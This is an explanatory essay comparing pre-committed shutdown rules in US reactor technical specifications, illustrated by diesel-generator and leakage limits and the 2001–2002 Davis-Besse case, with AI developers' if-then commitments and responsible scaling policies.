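# Pre-committed shutdown criteria in reactor technical specifications and AI if-then commitments

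## What a pre-committed stopping rule is

A pre-committed stopping rule requires people to stop or restrict an activity if a condition specified in advance is met. US nuclear power plants have operated under such rules for decades. Each reactor's operating licence includes legally binding technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits and how long the operator has to act when the plant falls outside one. Since 2023, several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have written similar rules for themselves, which began as voluntary promises. Under these rules, usually called if-then commitments, a company will stop work on a model that has a specified dangerous capability unless specified safeguards are in place.

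### Reactors and their regulator

A nuclear power plant boils water to make electricity, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting atoms, according to the *Reactor Concepts Manual* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. In a pressurized water reactor, one of the two types in commercial use in the United States, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop. The steam drives a turbine. According to the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors*, electric pumps normally powered by the grid keep water moving past the fuel. If the grid connection fails, other pumps supply emergency cooling water, and on-site diesel generators can power them.

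Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, but the fuel stays hot because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off energy, called decay heat. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) describes removing this heat as the key factor in many accident scenarios. Based on the figures in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70 megawatts of heat immediately after shutdown, perhaps 20 after an hour and 10 after a day, and the heat remains significant for weeks or months. The plant therefore remains hazardous after a shutdown order and still needs water, pumps and electricity. A fault in one of those may be the reason for the order.

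Congress created the NRC in 1974 as an independent agency that works through licensing, inspection and enforcement. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), the companies that hold the licences are responsible for designing, building and operating their plants safely, and the agency oversees them. The United States has 94 operating power reactors, and each plant site has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC can order a plant to shut down. It also reviews and approves licence changes, so an operator cannot change its limits on its own.

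### Frontier models and tests of dangerous capability

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar examples.

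Developers cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so they have to test for them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do grave harm itself or help someone else do it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) with the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant expertise the model, basic equipment, and moderate amounts of time and money. A control group would have search engines and textbooks but no model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean producing and releasing the weapon.

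Evaluators therefore approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, which shows the steps at which advice helps most. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler sets of chemistry and biology questions.

Answering questions is easier than coaching a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly on the questions probably could not do the coaching, but a model that does well may still be unable to. Clumsy prompting can also hide an ability that a more skilled user would find, and a model that has memorised similar questions can look more able than it is. Developers can leave a buffer for some of these errors by setting the alarm below the level that worries them.

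Karnofsky thought in September 2024 that even the best models probably lacked the coaching ability. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that current language models could give detailed advice relevant to creating a biological weapon.

### Why decide beforehand

Suppose a reactor operator finds that a backup diesel generator does not work. Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt plant brings an immediate, known loss of 24,000 megawatt-hours of output a day. Continuing to run it will very probably do no harm. The NRC classes a plant event as an accident "precursor" if the chance that it would lead to core damage, or the increase in that chance, was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Even a significant precursor may therefore be very unlikely to lead to core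 damage.

In the simplest terms, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that continuing will cause harm (*p*), multiplied by the size of that harm (*H*), is greater than the cost of stopping (*C*). *C* is certain, immediate and falls on the people making the decision. *H* falls largely on others, and *p* is an estimate, which people under pressure can argue down. An AI developer with a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to release is in much the same position.

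Experience corrects this slowly, if at all. A manager who carries on a hundred times, at an independent one-in-a-thousand risk each time, has about a 90 per cent chance of having no accidents, which will look like proof of good judgement. The safety researcher David Woods draws on two accident reports which found that pressure for faster and cheaper production, together with poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, led managers to accept riskier and riskier decisions without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* covers a more general form of the problem, in which a person's lasting concerns stay the same throughout but the person still makes a series of choices that serves them very badly.

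When a rule is set in advance, people argue about *p* and *H* before anyone has a particular plant or product at stake. But the people who write the rule know less than those who will later face the fault, so they may order a stop that turns out to be pointless or overlook the condition that matters. In AI, they are also writing about systems that do not exist yet.

### The seven parts of a rule

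Any rule of this kind has to settle seven matters, even if it settles some of them by silence.

- The trigger is the observed condition that brings the rule into play. For a reactor it might be a generator that cannot do its job. For an AI developer it is usually a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which extra requirements apply. The computing power that went into training would be easier for outsiders to check, but experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that it is too imperfect a proxy for risk to use alone.
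- Someone has to measure the trigger, that is, decide whether the condition holds. In both fields the first judgement normally belongs to the organisation that would pay for stopping.
- The required action is what must happen next. It can be a full halt or something milder, such as tighter security or a restricted release. Here the experts in the same survey did not agree on what AI companies should do after a breach.
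- The time allowed is the interval between finding the condition and completing the action. Reactor operators call it the completion time, or simply the clock.
- Permitted exceptions are the circumstances in which the activity may continue although the trigger has occurred. The NRC, for example, can decide not to enforce a licence requirement for a limited period, a practice that it calls enforcement discretion.
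- Someone has the power to amend the rule. A reactor operator applies to the NRC for a change to its licence. An AI developer with a voluntary policy can publish a new version.
- Someone enforces the rule, by checking compliance and imposing a cost for a breach. A rule can also have no enforcer beyond the organisation's own conscience and its reputation.

The value of a stopping rule's other parts depends on how the rule can be amended and enforced. The standard illustration is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he later begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both orders come from the captain, and the later one might rest on better information, for example if the ship has sprung a leak and needs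 every hand. Outsiders face the same problem when a company amends its own stopping rule just as the rule begins to hurt the company, because it could make the same amendment to correct a real mistake or because it has lost its nerve.

### Where the AI commitments came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, by any method. A developer with a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singles out the policy's commitment to pause when safety procedures fall behind.

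METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. In its example, the developer tests whether its models can help build biological weapons. If a model can, and the developer cannot reliably prevent users from getting that help, the developer does not deploy the model, even inside the company. If the developer cannot protect the model's weights from theft, it secures them as well as it can and builds no further models of that kind until its security is good enough. For far more extreme capabilities, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

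METR's proposal has most of the seven parts. The clock is hard to find, because METR wanted developers to catch warning signs "promptly" but proposed no number of days. The developer can amend its own commitments, but changes should not be rushed or opaque. METR also described an exception in which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling if it judged the risk from other companies' continued scaling to be unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

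METR expected the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt only if dangerous capabilities appeared. METR acknowledged that this depends on accurate tests, and it was not sure anyone could build evaluations that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It revised the text in October 2023 after readers worried that people would see such policies as a substitute for regulation.

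Governments took up the approach on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

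That is a strong required action, but the companies kept control of most of the other terms. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The text in AGORA also lets them change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, and it contains no penalty for a breach. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. By December 2025, on METR's count, four more companies had joined and twelve had published policies. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

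In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published Karnofsky's introduction to "if-then commitments", a term he took from another paper. He wrote as an advocate who had worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly, and who had privately encouraged companies to adopt such commitments. His two main aims were to create prototypes for regulation and to give developers a roadmap. Through voluntary commitments, companies could learn which tests and safeguards work in practice before any legislature required them, and a company that expects a capability in two years could begin hiring and building the safeguards now. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safeguards because they could not release powerful models without them. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky,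 2024), proposed six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

He imagined more voluntary commitments over the first one to two years, then formal industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps as soon as about two years after he wrote. He did not intend voluntary commitments to be enough on their own. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he warned that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and argued that regulators should be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves.

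He listed other weaknesses too. The science was immature, and many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. It is also hard to know in advance whether a given risk outweighs the model's benefits. The method suits discrete, preventable catastrophes much better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

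If careful developers keep their commitments while careless ones rush ahead, the careless ones could take the lead. To address this, Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which would let a developer stop adhering to them if a rival outside the system was close to building more capable models. He hoped that this situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had mostly shown interest in making such commitments.

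## How technical specifications force a reactor to shut down

The company that wants to run a US reactor proposes its technical specifications. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), anyone applying for an operating licence must submit specifications and summarise the reasons for them. The applicant derives them from its safety analysis report, which analyses how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. For example, if the analysis assumes a maximum cooling-water pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set that pressure as the limit, according to the NRC's training text *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*. A plant outside its specifications may therefore be in a state that its safety analysis does not cover. Once the NRC approves the specifications, they become part of the licence.

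### What 10 CFR 50.36 requires

The shutdown rules come mainly from four kinds of requirement: safety limits, limiting safety system settings, limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) and surveillance requirements. The regulation also requires specifications for the plant's design features, management, procedures and record-keeping.

Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant, such as the wall of the cooling system. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (Revision 5, 2021) is the agency's template for one manufacturer's pressurized water reactors. It limits the pressure of the cooling water to 2,735 pounds per square inch and requires the temperature at the centre of fresh fuel to stay below 5,080°F (about 2,800°C). If a running reactor exceeds either limit, operators have one hour to bring it back within the limit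 and shut it down. The company cannot restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

Limiting safety system settings are the points at which automatic equipment acts. The company must choose them so that the equipment corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. For example, if pressure climbs too high, the control rods drop into the core without waiting for a human decision.

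LCOs leave more to people. Each one sets the lowest level of equipment function or performance at which the reactor may keep running. Much of the equipment they cover is on standby, so a plant can keep generating electricity normally while some of it is broken. When a plant does not meet an LCO, the company must "shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until it does. Allowing remedial action gives operators time for repairs, and most of the detail in the specifications concerns what they must do during that time.

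The regulation requires an LCO for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

- instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the boundary holding the cooling water;
- conditions that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit an accident;
- anything else that operating experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

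Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant still meets its LCOs. In the Westinghouse template, for instance, operators start each backup diesel generator every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour.

### From custom texts to a common template

The regulation dates from December 1968, before the NRC existed. At first each company wrote specifications for its own plant. According to the NRC training manual, these custom specifications varied greatly in content, and company staff and government inspectors interpreted them differently. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing a standard text for each manufacturer's design.

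Older technical specifications set out their actions in prose. Under one NRC document in this style, operators who have lost a connection to the grid must restore it within 72 hours, or else put the reactor in hot standby within the next 6 hours and cold shutdown within the following 30. The improved standard specifications, which came out of long public meetings between NRC staff, reactor owners and manufacturers, put the same kind of instruction into a three-column table. The NRC first published them in September 1992 and revised them in April 1995.

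The 1990s reform also narrowed what belonged in the licence. The NRC published its criteria for LCOs in a 1993 policy statement and added them to 10 CFR 50.36 in 1995. Companies could then move items that did not meet the criteria into other documents, such as a Technical Requirements Manual, which a company can change through its own controlled process without a licence amendment. This is attractive because, according to the training manual, amendments are costly and can take a long time.

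The template is not binding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* explains that each reactor has its own specifications, and that companies with older licences did not have to rewrite theirs to fit the new criteria. As a result, deadlines differ between reactors. The template gives operators 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, while one plant's specifications in the NRC files allow 7 days, and a temporary note extends this to 14 days while workers clean and coat a fuel tank.

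*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, which would apply to both existing and new plants. The NRC described the proposal as its most comprehensive update to nuclear power plant licensing in decades.

### What counts as shut down

A reactor shuts down in stages. The specifications divide its states into six modes, and a required action usually specifies the mode that operators must reach. These are the modes in the Westinghouse template, though the exact temperatures can vary by plant.

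| Mode | Name | State of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction running, above 5% of full power |
| 2 | Startup | Chain reaction running or close to it, at 5% of full power or less |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, cooling water at 350°F (177°C) or hotter |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, cooling water between 200°F and 350°F (93–177°C) |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, cooling water at 200°F (93°C) or cooler |
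| 6 | Refuelling | At least one bolt on the reactor vessel's lid not fully tightened |

The formal boundary between Modes 2 and 3 is a multiplication factor of 0.99. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction sustains itself at a factor of 1 and dies away below 1.

Reaching Mode 3 (hot standby) is the costly step for the company because the plant then stops selling electricity. The later steps also matter for safety, because in hot standby the cooling water is still hot and pressurized and the fuel still gives off decay heat.

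### A broken diesel generator, hour by hour

LCO 3.8.1 in the template covers the plant's supplies of alternating current. In Modes 1 to 4, the plant must have two separate connections to the grid and two diesel generators. These are the rows that apply when one diesel generator breaks, in simplified wording:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| B. One diesel generator is inoperable | B.1 Check that the grid connections are correctly set up and have power | 1 hour, then once every 8 hours |
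| | B.2 If equipment that depends on the broken diesel has a backup that is also inoperable, declare that equipment inoperable | 4 hours from discovering both faults |
| | B.3 Establish that the other diesel does not share the fault, or test it by starting it | 24 hours |
| | B.4 Repair the broken diesel | 72 hours |
| G. Operators miss one of these deadlines | G.1 Reach Mode 3 | 6 hours |
| | G.2 Reach Mode 4 | 12 hours |

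The left-hand column describes a way of failing to meet the LCO. The middle column lists what operators must do about it, and the right-hand column gives the time limit. Each limit runs from when the plant enters the condition in that row, so the 12 hours for reaching Mode 4 include the 6 for reaching Mode 3.

Suppose the senior operator on shift declares a diesel generator inoperable at 8 a.m. on Monday. The crew must check the grid connections by 9 a.m. and every 8 hours after that. By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, they must either rule out a shared fault in the other diesel or show that it starts. A contaminated batch of fuel, for example, could disable one engine and then the other.

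The repair deadline is 8 a.m. on Thursday. If the diesel works by then, the plant keeps operating. Otherwise, the reactor must be in hot standby by 2 p.m. and hot shutdown by 8 p.m., 84 hours after the declaration. If the repair succeeds at noon on Thursday, while the crew are reducing power, the shutdown requirement ends and they can raise power again.

The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to every company operating a power reactor, explains the reason for allowing 72 hours. Designers give safety systems spare parts and duplicate equipment so that no single failure can disable them. With one diesel out of service, the plant can still respond to an accident, but it can no longer tolerate a further failure in the same system. The letter calls the repair time a temporary relaxation of the single-failure requirement, and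 the 72-hour limit restricts how long the company can operate with this reduced margin.

Separate NRC guidance on lost power supplies gives another reason to delay a shutdown. During the allowed hours, grid operators can increase generation elsewhere or disconnect selected customers, so that losing the plant does not destabilise the grid. They can also put off the shutdown until demand is lower. A stable grid also helps the reactor, because its cooling pumps normally run on grid power.

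Operators have less time to make repairs as the plant loses more of its power supplies. They have 24 hours to restore one supply if both grid connections fail, 12 hours if one grid connection and one diesel generator fail, and 2 hours if both diesel generators fail. If three or more supplies fail, they must immediately follow a default shutdown rule, LCO 3.0.3.

The template is stricter about starting a reactor than about keeping it running. A reactor at full power can run for three days with a broken diesel generator, but a reactor in cold shutdown cannot start up with a generator broken. A company can start up with faults in some other equipment after assessing and managing the risk, but the template specifically rules that out for diesel generators.

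In other ways the shutdown requirements have become looser. The older prose specification required a plant that had lost a grid connection to go to cold shutdown, whereas the current template requires only hot shutdown for the same fault. Hot shutdown can be safer when electricity is the problem, because the plant can still use its steam generators to remove decay heat as well as its electrically driven cooling system.

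Plants with NRC approval for a Risk Informed Completion Time Program can also calculate a repair time longer than 72 hours. They do this with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how likely different combinations of failures are to damage the core. The calculated time cannot exceed 30 days, and the company must recalculate it whenever relevant equipment goes in or out of service. If a second fault makes the new limit shorter than the time already elapsed, the shutdown clocks start.

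### A leak where the limit is zero

LCO 3.4.13 limits how much water may leak from the reactor coolant system. It allows up to 10 gallons (38 litres) a minute from identified sources, such as a pump seal, and 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Up to 150 gallons a day may leak through any one steam generator into the separate loop that feeds the turbine. No pressure boundary leakage is allowed, meaning leakage through a fault in a pipe wall, the reactor vessel wall or the body of a component. Leakage past a seal or gasket does not count as pressure boundary leakage.

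This last rule applies to leaks of any size. A few drops weeping through a pipe wall put the plant under a deadline, even though a pump seal can lose 9 gallons a minute indefinitely. Seals wear in ordinary use, but a leak through solid metal means that a barrier has cracked or corroded, and the hole may grow.

If the senior operator determines at 8 a.m. that a pipe is leaking through its wall, the crew have until noon to isolate it from the rest of the system, for instance by closing a valve. If they cannot, the reactor must be in hot standby by 6 p.m. and hot shutdown by midnight. That gives them 16 hours in total, compared with 84 for the diesel. No valve can isolate a leak through the wall of the reactor vessel, so the crew will have to shut down.

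A plant can break the limit of zero leakage through cracks in the metal without anyone starting the shutdown clock, because the cracks can go undetected. This happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before 2002. Every 72 hours operators calculate a water balance, which shows how much water the system is losing but not where it is going. Until someone traces a leak to a crack, it counts as unidentified leakage, and the plant is allowed up to 1,440 gallons of that a day.

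The template partly addresses this by also making the loss of measurement a trigger. LCO 3.4.15 requires working leak detectors. Operators who lose one type generally have 30 days to restore it, if they check for leaks by other means at least once a day. If every required detector fails, they must enter LCO 3.0.3 immediately, even if no one has found a leak.

### LCO 3.0.3: the default is to shut down

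Most LCOs list actions for one failure at a time. The 1980 NRC letter explains why they do not go further: there are too many possible combinations of failures to list. LCO 3.0.3 covers whatever the lists leave out, so that no set of faults can persist in which the plant is unprotected. It applies when the plant does not meet an LCO and one of these is also true:

- operators have not completed the listed actions, and no further listed action tells them what to do;
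- the specifications list no action for the situation;
- the listed action is to enter LCO 3.0.3.

Suppose operators find at 8 a.m. that two of the plant's accumulators, pressurised tanks that would flood the core with water if a large pipe broke, are inoperable. Under the template, operators have 24 hours to repair one accumulator in most cases, but with two or more inoperable they must go directly to LCO 3.0.3. They must begin action by 9 a.m. to shut down the reactor. It has to be in hot standby by 3 p.m. (7 hours after the discovery), hot shutdown by 9 p.m. (13 hours) and cold shutdown by 9 p.m. the next day (37 hours). They can stop the shutdown if they repair enough equipment to satisfy the accumulator LCO or one of its listed actions.

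Under LCO 3.0.3, the plant must shut down when the specifications don't cover a fault or combination of faults, unless the company finds a permitted reason to keep running. This applies even if nobody has proved that the situation is dangerous. The rule could instead have let the plant run in such cases.

The model text with the 1980 letter required a pressurized water reactor to be in hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30. The deadlines for hot standby and hot shutdown are now six hours later, while the limit for cold shutdown is still 37 hours. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), a draft from an industry group that proposes changes to the standard specifications, says that the 1980 letter introduced the hour of preparation to allow time to prepare for an orderly shutdown and coordinate with the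 grid. However, the letter's model text does not include that hour.

The Task Force objects that LCO 3.0.3 applies regardless of how much the fault matters to safety. Going quickly from full power to cold shutdown puts a lot of equipment through a major change of state, and people make more mistakes under a deadline. The Task Force therefore proposed allowing 24 hours before a shutdown in some unplanned cases. Its objection is persuasive when the broken equipment is on standby and the reactor is otherwise running steadily, but less so when several safety systems are out at once, because those systems would be unavailable if an accident happened during the extra day.

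### Who starts the clock, and when

A completion time normally begins when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation, not when the equipment breaks. The operator works for the company but also holds a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and so is personally answerable for the judgement.

Operators must start each diesel every 31 days to test it, but a general allowance lets them extend most test intervals by up to a quarter. A diesel that fails unnoticed just after a test could therefore stay broken for almost 39 days before anyone tries to start it and the 72-hour completion time begins. Frequent testing is as important as a short completion time in limiting how long a plant runs without its backup.

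The operator has to judge whether the equipment is operable, meaning able to perform its specified safety function. Everything the equipment needs to perform that function must also work, including its controls, power supply, cooling water and lubrication. For example, a diesel engine in perfect order is inoperable if it has no cooling water.

Deciding whether standby equipment works means predicting how it would perform in an accident. Sometimes a test gives a clear answer, such as whether a diesel generator reaches a set voltage and frequency within 10 seconds of starting. Often the evidence is less direct, such as an unusual vibration or a little corrosion, and the operator has to judge whether the machine would still do its job. If operators already know that equipment would fail a test, they must treat it as failed without waiting for the next scheduled test.

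Read strictly, the definition would make every pump and valve that relies on a broken diesel inoperable too, and each would start its own clock. The specifications prevent this through action B.2 in the diesel table, which lets the diesel's 72-hour limit govern as long as the duplicate equipment on the other side of the plant is operable. If a pump's backup is also broken, the plant may have lost the pump's function altogether, and operators have 4 hours before they must declare the pump inoperable and follow the rules for an inoperable pump.

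A company could also use overlapping faults to keep resetting the deadline. Suppose the template allows 7 days to repair one of two pumps. The first pump fails on day 0 and the second on day 5, and the crew repair the first an hour later. Counting 7 days from the second failure would give them until day 12 to repair the second pump. The template instead sets the deadline at the earlier of day 12 and 24 hours after the original deadline, so the second pump must be working by day 8.

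The template acknowledges that a plant could still alternate between conditions and run indefinitely without ever meeting the LCO. It calls this inconsistent with the basis of the completion times and requires the company to have administrative controls to prevent it. The plant that allows 7 days for a diesel sets a firmer limit of 14 days in total, counted from the first failure to meet the LCO.

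### Missed tests

If operators forget a required test, they do not know whether the equipment works, so the basic rule treats the LCO as unmet. This would start the time limit for the required actions, even though the equipment is probably fine. An exception called SR 3.0.3 (not to be confused with LCO 3.0.3) gives operators time to do the test first. After discovering the mistake, they can delay declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or the normal test interval, whichever is longer.

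For a monthly diesel test, the exception could add another 31 days. Operators can use it only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and the company must evaluate and manage the risk of any delay longer than 24 hours. If the equipment then fails, or if the delay ends without a test, operators must immediately declare the LCO unmet and begin the listed actions.

The specifications therefore require a shutdown when a combination of faults occurs that nobody foresaw, but when the company doesn't know whether equipment works because it forgot a test, they allow more time to do the test. This difference is reasonable if most late tests turn out well, since shutting down carries some risk of its own. But it depends on the company's opinion that the equipment will pass, when its evidence is out of date.

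### Emergencies and reports

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows operators to take reasonable action that departs from the licence or its technical specifications, but only in an emergency. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and the operators must see no action within the rules that would protect people adequately. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure, and the company must report it to the NRC. A company cannot use the exception merely to avoid an expensive outage.

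The company must also report any shutdown that the technical specifications require. It must notify the NRC within four hours of starting the shutdown, under 10 CFR 50.72, and submit a written Licensee Event Report within 60 days of completing it, under 10 CFR 50.73.

### How often the rules bite, and what a day costs

For its draft, the Technical Specifications Task Force searched ten years of Licensee Event Reports, from 2010 to 2020. It found 52 immediate shutdowns that the specifications required, in about 1,000 reactor-years of operation. That is one for every 19 years of reactor operation, or about five a year across the 94 reactors now operating. At that rate, a reactor that runs for 40 years would have about two on average.

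The figure covers only immediate shutdowns. According to the Task Force, most required shutdowns come after a period allowed for repairs, so the total must be higher. The figure also leaves out cases where a crew finished a repair before time ran out, even though the rule changed what the crew did, perhaps by keeping them at work through the night.

The Task Force also compared the two sets of reports and found that only about half of the shutdowns begun under LCO 3.0.3 were completed. It takes this as evidence that crews given more time would often not need to start a shutdown. The same figure can also support the existing rule, because requiring crews to begin reducing power within the hour often does not lead to a full outage. They can still stop the shutdown if they fix the fault, and in about half of cases something allowed them to stop.

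These numbers come from an industry group that was arguing for a looser rule and had reason to present immediate shutdowns as rare and often avoidable. Even by its numbers, the rule stops reactors several times a year, at plants that otherwise often run without a break from one refuelling to the next.

The cost of each shutdown depends mainly on the price of electricity. At an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. At $100, which is plausible during a heatwave, it loses $2.4 million. The company saves little by shutting down, because it has already bought the fuel and still has to pay its staff. The outage usually lasts longer than the repair because the crew have to heat the plant up again and raise power in stages.

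A shutdown loses a company around $1 million a day, which helps explain why companies press for more time. Suppose running the plant for one more day with a fault would add a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. On a simple comparison of expected costs, shutting down for that day would be worthwhile only if the accident would do at least about $1 trillion of harm. If the added chance were one in a thousand, $1 billion of harm would be enough. An operator facing a deadline may not know which estimate is closer to the truth, but LCO 3.0.3 requires a shutdown even if the risk is unknown.

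## Davis-Besse, 2001–2002: the shutdown order that was drafted and not issued

Davis-Besse is an 882-megawatt pressurized water reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC staff believed that it was probably leaking coolant through cracked metal, in violation of its licence, and drafted an order to shut it down for an inspection by the end of the year. The NRC never issued the order. Instead, the owner, FirstEnergy, agreed to a February 2002 shutdown. In March, its workers found that leaking coolant had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this the US commercial nuclear industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

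### Cracked nozzles at similar plants

The lid, or vessel head, was a steel cap 18 feet (5.5 metres) across and 6 inches (15 centimetres) thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for control rods. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which helps to control the chain reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it stays wet.

Engineers had known since the 1980s that nozzles made of this alloy could crack. The NRC did not consider the problem urgent because it expected the cracks to run lengthwise and to leak enough water for inspectors to notice before anything broke. In February 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found evidence against both assumptions. NRC's *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (Bulletin 2001-01, 2001) reports that two nozzles there had cracks running about 165 degrees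 around the tube. If such a crack grows far enough, the pressure inside the vessel can blow the nozzle out, letting coolant escape through the hole.

Each leaking nozzle at Oconee had also left less than a cubic inch of dried boric acid where it came through the lid. Workers spotted these deposits because they had cleaned the lid during the previous outage. They could have missed the deposits on a dirty lid or one covered by insulation.

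The NRC sent the bulletin to every operator of a pressurized water reactor on 3 August 2001. Operators of the reactors most at risk had to say whether they would inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Any that planned to inspect later had to explain why their plants would meet the regulations in the meantime. The bulletin required a reply but not an inspection.

Cracks had already been found in five reactors, and another seven were highly susceptible because they had run for about as long as Oconee at similar temperatures. According to GAO, the owners of all but two of the highly susceptible reactors planned to inspect them by the deadline. The owner of D.C. Cook unit 2 proposed mid-January, and the NRC agreed because that reactor had been shut down for about a month in the autumn. In September, FirstEnergy proposed inspecting the other reactor, Davis-Besse, in April 2002, after a refuelling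 shutdown already scheduled for 31 March.

### The draft order and the February compromise

In mid-September, NRC staff assessed Davis-Besse against five safety principles, which they took from guidance on licence amendments because the agency had none on ordering a shutdown. The principles covered compliance with inspection requirements, layers of protection, safety margins, added risk and monitoring. The staff concluded that the plant met only the first. By 26 October they were exchanging drafts of a shutdown order, according to an index of NRC documents.

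The deadline was hard to defend because, if the plant might be unsafe, it was not obvious why it should run until 31 December. Strosnider acknowledged the problem of setting a date instead of ordering an immediate shutdown in *Revised Davis Besse Order*, an e-mail to a colleague with one of the drafts. Steven Long, an NRC risk analyst, wrote in his memo *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003) that the agency had chosen the date mainly for practical reasons. Few contractors could do the inspections, and some plants already planned to shut down before then.

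The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, later found that staff could not explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than 1 January. Richard Meserve's *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), the NRC chairman's reply to the Inspector General, reproduces this finding and calls it misleading because the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date. Both points are fair. Almost any deadline looks arbitrary when someone asks for one more day, and the bulletin allowed such requests.

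On 21 November, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the draft order to the agency's commissioners. At the end of the month, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned. It also offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F (318°C to 314°C), which would slow the cracking, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out.

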